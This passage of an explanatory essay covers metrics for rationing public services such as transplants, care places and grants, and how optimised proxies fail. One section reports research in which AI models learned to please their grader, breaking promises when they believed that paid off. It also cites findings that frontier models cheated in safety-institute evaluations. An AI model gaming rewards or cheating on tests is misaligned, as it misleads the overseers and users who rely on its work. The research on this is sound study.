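| **Gain over a lifetime** | **27.5** | **11** |

The cap reverses the order. A patient group had warned of exactly this in 2015, three years before the scheme began.

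Sources disagree about how much younger patients lose. One liver specialist told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and 285 through other routes. Those figures disprove the specialist's claim, but they do not show that younger patients get the priority a lifetime measure would give them. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites BBC figures in which younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

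The score also omits quality of life. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked the service to include it and to give more weight to survival beyond five years. One patient described itching so severe that sleep was almost impossible. Another had planned how to end their life if it got any worse. These people might have survived for years without a transplant, which lowers their score.

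A separate fault affected people with liver cancer. Narayanan and colleagues report that the software predicted *longer* survival without a transplant for patients with cancer than for otherwise similar patients, probably because the developers had built separate models from two different groups of patients. In the scheme's first three years, people with cancer rarely got livers through the score.

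NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records two changes since then. The service updated the model's estimates in October 2022 to try to correct the cancer problem, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether patients without cancer were already in hospital. A formal review followed, and according to the British Liver Trust, its final report was due by summer 2025. Late that year, NHS Blood and Transplant said its statisticians were still helping to evaluate and carry out the resulting changes. The policy in force from October 2025 still ranks most adults by the score.

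It is hard to tell whether the scheme saves lives. Narayanan and colleagues say follow-up studies confirm that it does, but the official figures are less clear. Among adults who joined the list before the scheme began, 10 to 11 per cent died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Among those who joined afterwards, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the year, though COVID disrupted part of that period. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The score also determines fewer transplants than its reputation suggests. It directed about 2,400 livers to named patients in seven and a half years, while surgeons performed about 6,600 liver transplants in total.

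### English waiting-time targets

The number used in the liver scheme was wrong from the start, whereas waiting-time targets used a reasonable number that people changed their behaviour to meet.

From 2001, the English health service gave each hospital and ambulance service a star rating based on about 50 measures, including a few key targets. Managers who missed the targets risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet production planning.

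Reported performance improved greatly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by spring 2004, although more people were using the departments. Ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes since 1996, but some managed only 40 per cent until the target began to affect their star ratings. Then even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent.

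Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had health services similar to England's but without the star ratings. In March 2003, 10 per cent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with almost nobody in England. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes, has "no doubt" that the approach worked and says that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily".

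But staff had also found cheaper ways to meet the targets:

- In a third of ambulance services, there was evidence that someone had "corrected" response times to below eight minutes. A graph of one service's times showed a spike at eight minutes and very few just after it.
- Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until the emergency department could see them within four hours, since the clock started at the door. Those ambulances could not answer other calls.
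- To meet a limit on how long patients could wait on trolleys for a bed, hospitals put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds.
- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

The eye hospital is the clearest example of optimisation taking resources away from something the metric omits. New and returning patients needed the same doctors, but the metric included only new patients. The returning patients correspond to the columns for company and outings in the care-service table.

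Targets also discourage people from doing better than they have to. Managers who exceed this year's target can expect a harder one next year, and a service that already meets its target has little reason to improve. Bevan and Hood quote a Soviet saying that a wise director fulfils 105 per cent of the plan but never 125 per cent.

Nobody knows how much of the English improvement was real. Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit, and the studies they cite suggest that between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations gamed the figures. In 2004–05, hospitals recorded 96 per cent of emergency patients as seen within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had been. The survey figure was still up from 69 per cent two years earlier. It seems most likely that waits fell substantially, though by less than the government claimed, and that patients the targets didn't cover were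 somewhat worse off as a result.

### AI models that learn to please the grader

Hospital managers knew what the government wanted but chose to deliver only the number it measured. Researchers now have evidence that training can produce similar behaviour in AI models.

Developers improve many models through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model will act identically, so developers can't distinguish them with ordinary tests.

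Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate acting on what a grader rewards from acting on what developers want. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. If the model acted only on what its developers wanted, the first copy should have kept its promise more often than the second.

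The models came from different stages of a version of OpenAI's o3 training run that left out safety training.

| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late model was honest when it believed that honesty would score well. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend when they averaged 14 coding tests in which the disagreement was over style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use, although its strength varied between tests. They also studied a different OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, trained in a way that rewarded cheating on tests. The effect of the grader's supposed preferences on its behaviour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

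The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training because telling a model what the grader wants does not work well. Some models recognised being told this as a test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, which looks like good behaviour but is actually an attempt to please the grader.

These were unfinished models without safety training, so the percentages do not describe any product. But finished models cheat too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic were given clear rules and had to solve security puzzles to find hidden strings of text. All five tried shortcuts or prohibited actions,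 and the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 per cent.

None of these experiments involved public services. But suppose an agency trains a language model to write care plans and rewards it for plans with a high predicted gain in QALYs. The model could learn to use whatever wording raises the prediction, for example by describing patients as motivated even when they aren't. The agency would see scores rise and have no reason to suspect a problem until it checked how the patients were doing.

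### How each metric would probably fail

What follows is inference from the evidence above.

**QALYs** would reward clinics for picking easy patients. If a clinic is paid according to how much its patients improve, it earns the most from those who would have recovered anyway. Bevan and Hood mention anecdotal evidence that publishing surgeons' death rates made some of them reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain.

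Staff could also record people's health as better or worse, depending on the treatment. Ben's doctor would want him to look healthy after treatment, because a health weight of 0.81 instead of 0.60 would give him 8.1 QALYs and Carla's place. Carla's doctor would want her to look sick beforehand. Recording her untreated weight as 0.35 instead of 0.40 would raise her gain from 8.0 to 9.0, putting her ahead again. Neither doctor would have to lie, because the difference between "moderate" and "severe" pain is often a matter of opinion. NICE's severity weights have cut-offs, which would give staff another reason to adjust what they record.

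**WELLBYs** would reward services for changing people's survey answers. A service could send its survey the day after an outing, have a friendly care worker ask the questions, or teach clients to expect less. If this raised the answers of 1,000 people by half a point for a year, it would count as 500 WELLBYs, worth £6.5 million at HM Treasury's value of £13,000 each. Few real improvements of that size cost so little. The checks for scale shift would detect only some of this.

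A metric based on money would favour the rich even if nobody gamed it. Software that searches 10,000 areas for the highest willingness to pay will mostly pick the richest ones, because income varies far more between areas than the effect of a typical safety measure does. Distributional weights fix that, but they let people gain priority by appearing poorer than they are.

**Need scores** such as I-CAN would reward reported dependence. Two people with the same condition may get different budgets because one describes a typical day and the other describes their worst day. Providers have a stronger incentive to keep scores high, because good care can reduce their income. Suppose an agency pays a provider $1,000 a month for each point of need. If a care worker teaches a client to wash without help and the score falls by two points, the provider loses $2,000 a month.

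Capability scores would have a subtler version of the same problem, because an agency could raise them by offering options people can't really use, such as a free bus pass in a village with no bus.

### Looking for the failure before launch

A designer can look for most of these problems in old records or a small trial.

1. Rank past cases by score and compare the predicted benefit with what happened, first for the top 10 per cent, then the top 1 per cent and then the top 0.1 per cent. A widening gap is normal. If the real benefit *falls* near the top, the score has heavy-tailed errors or somebody is gaming it.
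2. List what the metric leaves out, and check whether any of it uses the same staff or money as what it counts. Track those things as the score rises.
3. Plot the scores on either side of every cut-off. A spike just past the line, like the one in the ambulance times, suggests that staff are adjusting the figures.
4. Pay someone to raise the score without helping anyone, and see how long it takes.

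The first check needs outcomes for people with very high scores, and there may be few such people. It also has to use an outcome that the system did not help to produce. If the same provider reports both the need and the recovery, the two reports will agree regardless of what happened to the client.

### When maximising a proxy still wins

It would be easy to conclude from all this that agencies should leave the decisions to experienced people. But human judgement is also a proxy, and often a worse one. With bell-curve errors, choosing the best of 100 options produces an average benefit of

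2.5 × r

standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the judgement and the true benefit. The score in the first table has an r of 0.71 and produces 1.8. A committee with an r of 0.3 would produce 0.75. If each unit is a year of life, the committee costs a year per decision, and nobody will write an article about it because no formula exists to criticise.

The older systems had similar problems. Under the regional liver scheme, a patient's chances depended partly on where the donor had died. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which ranking patients by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life. Narayanan and colleagues generally oppose using predictions to make decisions about people, but they do not object to it outright here. They note that doctors used to make these choices without much formal reasoning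 or accountability, and that a written formula at least gives people something to argue about. Patients were able to discover the five-year cap because the formula was written down.

Good intentions do not solve the problem either. In the 1990s, very high numbers of children were dying after heart surgery at a hospital in Bristol. Bevan and Hood use its staff as an example of people who tried honestly and did not hide their results. (The star ratings would not have caught this, since those deaths did not affect them.)

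Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify conditions under which optimising a proxy helps. If the metric includes the goods that currently bring the most welfare for the resources they use, and the machine wastes nothing, small improvements in the score are certain to improve people's lives. The first half of the care-service table shows this pattern. It also fits English hospitals in 2001, where waits were so long that almost any pressure to shorten them was likely to help.

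A proxy is worth maximising when it tracks benefit better than the available judges do, rarely produces very large errors, and covers what people most lack, and when the people who gain from a high score can't easily change it. The liver score does well on the last condition because most of its inputs are facts such as blood test results and age. Its main fault is that its time horizon is too short, which seems a better reason to extend the horizon than to return to regional lists.

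With need scores, by contrast, the person who answers the questions, or the provider who helps them answer, benefits directly from a higher score, and both will learn which answers matter. A caseworker who visits Dev at home may be less consistent than the formula, but she can see whether he can get out of the front door.

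## Combine several metrics and set limits on the system

A caseworker can find out that Dev is stuck indoors, but whether he gets a place still depends on the score. The table shows who gets the two places under the scores computed so far. The last column adds a rule that a disability must not lower the value of extending someone's life, so Ben's added years count as much as Ana's.

| Score | Who gets the places | With the rule |
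|---|---|---|
| QALYs or DALYs | Ana and Carla | Ana and Ben |
| QALYs with NICE's severity weights | Ana and Ben | Ana and Ben |
| evLYG, HYT or GRACE | Ana and Ben | Ana and Ben |
| WELLBYs, neutral point of 1 | Ana and Ben | Ana and Ben |
| WELLBYs, neutral point of 5 | Carla, and either Ana or Ben | Carla, and either Ana or Ben |
| Capability | Dev and Ana | Dev, and either Ana or Ben |

(Willingness to pay is missing because the example does not give anyone's income.)

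Ana gets a place or ties for one under every score, and each of the other three gets a place under at least one score. The rule makes Ana and Ben equal under every score, which decides who gets the second place under QALYs but creates a tie under capability. An agency that cannot decide which metric is right can still combine them or limit the effect of any one of them.

### Add the scores together

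In multi-criteria decision analysis, an agency lists the things it cares about, scores each option on each of them, puts the scores on a common scale and adds them up:

composite = Σ (weight × scaled score).

Suppose the agency uses QALYs, WELLBYs with a neutral point of 1, and capability, and divides each person's score by the highest score on that metric. With equal weights, Ana's combined score is 0.97, Ben's 0.82, Carla's 0.61 and Dev's 0.43. Ben keeps the second place as long as QALYs get less than about 60 per cent of the weight and capability gets less than about 65 per cent. So people who disagree about the weights can often agree on the result, which is the best argument for a composite.

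The three metrics overlap, however, so saving a life earns points on all of them. The scaling also means that a new applicant with a very large gain in life satisfaction would shrink everyone else's scores on that metric, which could change the order of two people already on the list. Fixing the top of each scale in advance prevents this, as it does for HYT.

The best-documented composite in use ranks Americans waiting for a lung transplant. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's organ-sharing rules, introduced it in March 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and the ones in force since 7 May 2026:

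| What earns points | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Long expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that make a match hard to find | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18, or having donated an organ | 25 | 23.6 |
| Being close to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

Valapour et al. explain that OPTN based the weights partly on revealed-preference studies, which infer weights from how people or existing policies rank patients. The committee of policymakers then asked for more analysis.

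The early results were good. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* compares the first year with the period before. Transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting, and removals from the list because of death or severe illness fell from 24 to 17. The national transplant registry, SRTR, also reports a large increase in donors, which may explain some of the improvement. Women still got transplants at a lower rate than men, but HealthDay's *Women continue to be less likely to receive lung transplants than men* reports that the adjusted ratio improved from 0.68 to 0.84.

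A composite metric is easy to adjust, which has both helped and hurt. OPTN changed the points for blood type after six months, and its *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* records that transplant rates for people with type O then rose. The 2026 change, which gave more weight to distance, was more controversial. Organ distributors had increasingly been giving lungs to people out of turn, and *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* (Halpern, Singh and colleagues, 2025) linked this practice to medically complex lungs going to less urgent patients. OPTN's board hoped that shorter journeys would make the ranking easier for distributors to follow.

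The change was larger than the weights alone show, because the board also replaced the formula that converts distance into points. Under the old published formula, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor's hospital received about 1.3 fewer points than a patient 400 nautical miles away. Under the new one, the difference is 9 points.

Suppose two patients differ only in distance and urgency. Without a transplant, the patient 400 miles away would be expected to live for nine of the next twelve months, and the one 1,000 miles away for three. The sicker patient used to rank ahead by about 8 points, but now the nearer one ranks ahead by 0.2. Anyone checking a composite score should therefore compare pairs of people like this rather than rely on the table of weights.

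A composite is also still one number, and software that optimises it hard will favour whichever component adds the most points for the least money. Averaging reduces small, independent errors, but a gross mistake that adds 20 to one of three equally weighted metrics still adds 6.7 to the average. That would usually be enough to rank the option above every accurately scored one among 1,000, and the mistake could occur in any of the three metrics. The lung score limits this danger by capping the points for each component.

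### Rank only where the metrics agree

An agency can avoid weights by ranking one person above another only if no metric ranks them the other way round. Amartya Sen has long defended partial rankings of this kind. With the same three metrics, Ana ranks above both Ben and Carla, and the other four pairs are left unranked. Only Dev could outrank Ana, so she is certain of one of the two places, and a panel can discuss who should get the other.

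When the metrics disagree about which of two people should come first, a panel can decide. This concentrates human judgement on the cases where values conflict, but the number of those cases grows quickly as metrics are added. Three unrelated metrics will agree on only a quarter of all pairs, and five on a sixteenth. A panel cannot discuss most of the pairs in a queue of 1,000 people, so it would have to stick to those near the cut-off. The method also treats a trivial disagreement like a large one.

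Metrics can also agree because they share a fault. Ana ranks above Ben because his disability lowers his score on both QALYs and capability, while the two score equally on WELLBYs. A panel that reviewed only disagreements between metrics would never discuss that comparison.

### Weight metrics by confidence in the views behind them

The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord treat doubt about ethics much like doubt about facts. In their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), they propose choosing the option with the highest

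expected choiceworthiness = Σ (confidence in a view × value of the option on that view).

QALYs and WELLBYs have no common unit, so each view's scores need rescaling before they can be combined. Where views cannot otherwise be compared, MacAskill and his co-authors favour giving each view's scores the same variance, so that no view dominates just because its numbers are large.

Suppose officials have 45 per cent confidence in capability, 35 per cent in QALYs and 20 per cent in life satisfaction. If they used capability alone, Dev and Ana would get the places. If they weight the rescaled scores by their confidence in each metric, Ana gets 0.78, Ben 0.14, Dev −0.39 and Carla −0.53. Ben gets the second place because he does badly on none of the metrics, even though capability and QALYs both rank him third.

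The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a moral parliament, in which each view has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. In this example, all 100 delegates would accept Ana. Ben would then beat Dev by 55 votes to 45 and Carla by 65 to 35. Over many decisions, delegates could also trade votes. For example, the capability delegates might give way on hospital places in return for more spending on home care.

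Weighting by confidence uses nearly the same arithmetic as a composite, but a composite can treat health and friendship as two parts of a good life, whereas confidence weights express doubt about which account of a good life is correct. It is hard to say whose doubt should count, since an agency does not have beliefs as a person does. Nobody can check whether a weight such as 45 per cent is right, either. The outcome of a parliament also depends on its bargaining rules, and there is no agreement on what those should be.

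The exercise still seems useful for finding decisions that hold up under any reasonable split of confidence. It is less suitable for questions of rights. An official who is 70 per cent sure that Ben's disability should not count against him would still apply part of the discount, and US rules forbid even a small one.

### Set limits that no score can override

To apply limits, the agency writes down its bans and guaranteed minimums, discards every option that violates one, and then compares the scores of the remaining options. The limits protect people without requiring anyone to assign a value to what is protected.

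Minimums can prevent much of the harm from an incomplete metric. In the earlier care-service example, software that counted only washing and meals lowered total welfare from 16 to 14.1. If company and outings each had to stay at 3 or above, the same software would raise it to 18.8, close to the maximum of 20.

However, the software would hold company and outings at exactly 3, so a minimum has to be good enough to live with. Too many minimums can also exhaust the budget, so the agency needs to decide in advance which ones to relax. The wording matters too, because a guarantee that Dev can leave home twice a week is harder to evade than a guarantee of an assessment.

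The ban on disability discounts has a larger effect in the running example than any change of weights. Under the ban, Ben ties with Ana and ranks above Carla on all three metrics, so only Dev's position remains in dispute. If a separate budget then guarantees Dev the help he needs to get around, Ana and Ben get the two places under every score in the table except WELLBYs with a neutral point of 5. The money for that guarantee could have helped someone else, perhaps Carla.

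### Choose at random among good options

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to always choosing the highest-scoring option. It starts with the options people would ordinarily consider and how often they would choose each. It then ranks the options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the best 10 per cent.

Unlike a system that maximises the score, a quantilizer limits the average harm that the score misses. If ordinary choices cause an average hidden harm of c, a quantilizer's choices cause at most c/q on average. With q at 10 per cent, the limit is ten times the ordinary harm.

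The earlier search of 1,000 options shows the trade-off. With rare gross errors, taking the highest score produced an average benefit of 1.0. Choosing at random from the top 10 per cent would produce about 1.2, and from the top 1 per cent about 1.7. But without gross errors, the highest score produced 2.3, so choosing at random sacrifices considerable benefit when the data are good. The guarantee also offers little protection if ordinary decisions were already doing great harm.

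A quantilizer is better suited to choosing among spending plans than among patients in a queue. A patient with by far the strongest claim would rightly object to losing a place to someone picked at random from the top 10 per cent. A lottery among people whose claims are nearly equal is a better way to use chance when choosing between patients.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends such lotteries with an argument from the philosopher John Broome. He argues that someone with a claim to a resource is owed something even if another person's claim is slightly stronger, and that a chance of getting the resource gives them part of what they are owed. The paper adds that when many decision-makers use similar scores, they can keep choosing the same candidates and never learn how the others would have done. A lottery near the cut-off also helps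 with this problem, because the agency can measure how much the service helped by comparing the winners with the losers.

Lotteries waste benefit when the claims are not close. A coin toss between Ana and Carla for one place would lose an average of 0.25 QALYs compared with choosing Ana, but a toss between Dev and Ana would lose 3.25. The agency should decide how close scores must be for a lottery before it sees them, base that margin on how much scores vary when staff repeat the assessment, and allow each person one entry per round. Under the capability score with the disability rule, Ana and Ben tie exactly, and a lottery is the obvious way to decide between them.

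### Who sets the weights

Every one of these methods leaves somebody to choose weights, minimums or margins. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, argued in the 1990s that people will go on disagreeing about fair rationing, so a decision's legitimacy depends on how the decision-makers reach it. They set four conditions:

- Publicity: anyone can see the decision and the reasons for it.
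- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on the question.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and new evidence can change it.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the other three happen.

The 2026 lung change only partly met these conditions. OPTN published the formulas, and the change expires after 12 months unless the board takes public comment and adopts a permanent version. But the board acted before asking the public. According to the minutes in OPTN (2025), OPTN's lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the system then, but voted 9–0, with three abstentions, for this version if the board insisted on acting. Comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* cite a letter in which 17 patient groups objected to the lack of consultation and warned of more deaths among high-risk patients.

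These conditions make bad weights easier to find and correct, though a fair process can still produce them.

An agency could also ask the public directly. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried this for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors (*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, 2020). They asked 100 people online which traits should affect priority. Age, health-related behaviour and general health came up most often. Another 289 people then chose between pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age, past drinking and whether they had skin cancer in remission.

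The researchers converted the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

chance that people choose patient i over patient j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003. These scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how much more that patient's life is worth. A system that added up the scores would save one patient of the first kind over 300 of the second.

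Freedman and colleagues avoided this by using the scores only to break ties between plans that produced the maximum number of transplants. In simulations, the software matched the favoured patients nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all the effect was on pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, made little difference.

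Using public weights only to break ties is a sensible precaution, but it does not make the weights fair. Cancer counts as a disability in UK law, for example, so a British agency would have to check these weights against its ban on discounts. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their results directly and would involve patients, donors and doctors in any real version.

People's answers also change. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) gave participants the same kidney choices ten times over two weeks and found their answers unstable enough to warn against building models on single answers. In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some people changed their minds about which traits mattered while explaining their reasons. Such changes may reflect careful thought rather than noise. An agency should repeat its questions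 and let people discuss them before treating the answers as the public's view.

### A grant that people could not contest

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults with little or no income. People had to apply online. Software then checked government databases and queried banks for the amount of money that had entered each applicant's account that month. If the total exceeded R624, the applicant was refused.

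In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found much of this unconstitutional. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) noted that all sides accepted the databases were unreliable. A study the claimants cited suggested that out-of-date employment records would wrongly exclude about 35 per cent of eligible people. Deposits were also a poor proxy for whether people could support themselves, because the bank check counted every deposit as income, whatever it was for, even when relatives shared an account.

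Rejected applicants could appeal but could not submit new evidence. Someone whose brother had used her account to receive his wages had no way to prove it, so the appeal could only repeat the original mistake. The government conceded the appeal process was too narrow. The judge struck down the ban on new evidence, along with the online-only rule and both automated checks.

Approvals had fallen from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when stricter rules took effect. The government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 at that time, so the checks were not the only cause. Even so, the judge concluded that officials were using the checks to keep eligible people out and save money. The government argued that a grant on this scale needs protection from fraud. It also says obeying the ruling could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill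 Treasury on SRD grant*.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's case on 25 August 2026 and has yet to rule. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that, as of late November, about 8 million people receive the grant and a planned replacement is on hold until the judgment. The claimants say in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (Institute for Economic Justice, 2026) that the Treasury is pushing similar checks onto grants for children, disabled people and older people.

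The ruling does not forbid automation. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), legal scholar Mark Gaffley says automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring. A working appeals process is part of that monitoring because it is often the only way an agency learns that its proxy has failed.

### A specification to fill in

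An agency should write down the following before it buys or builds a system. The last column gives sample entries for a hospital that treats people like Ana, Ben and Carla.

| Item | What to write down | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The unit of benefit, its version and whose judgements it uses | evLYG, with a constant of 0.851 and the 2026 UK value set |
| Proxy | What the model predicts, and how closely that has tracked real benefit | Survival with and without treatment, checked against past patients |
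| Rule | How benefits add up, any priority weights and the margin for a lottery | Plain sum, with a draw when repeat assessments could reverse the order |
| Limits | Bans and minimums, and which gives way if money runs out | No discount on extending disabled people's lives; basic pain relief for all |
| Outcomes monitored but not optimised | What the metric omits, who measures it and what result stops the system | Deaths and daily functioning among people refused, measured by independent clinicians |
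| Review date | When the rule lapses unless someone renews it | Twelve months after launch |
| Appeal route | Who hears appeals, how fast and with what evidence | A clinician who can accept new evidence and overturn the decision within a week |

The monitored outcomes should stay out of the software's goal and training data so that they remain an independent check. They can still affect the vendor's fee if someone other than the vendor collects the figures.

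Patients and staff can help monitor the system. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) proposes nurse-led audits of the algorithms used in Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. It also proposes community impact statements and stronger rights to an explanation and an appeal. The agency should also record how many appeals succeed and why. If many succeed for the same reason, it should correct the rule for everyone, including people who never appealed.
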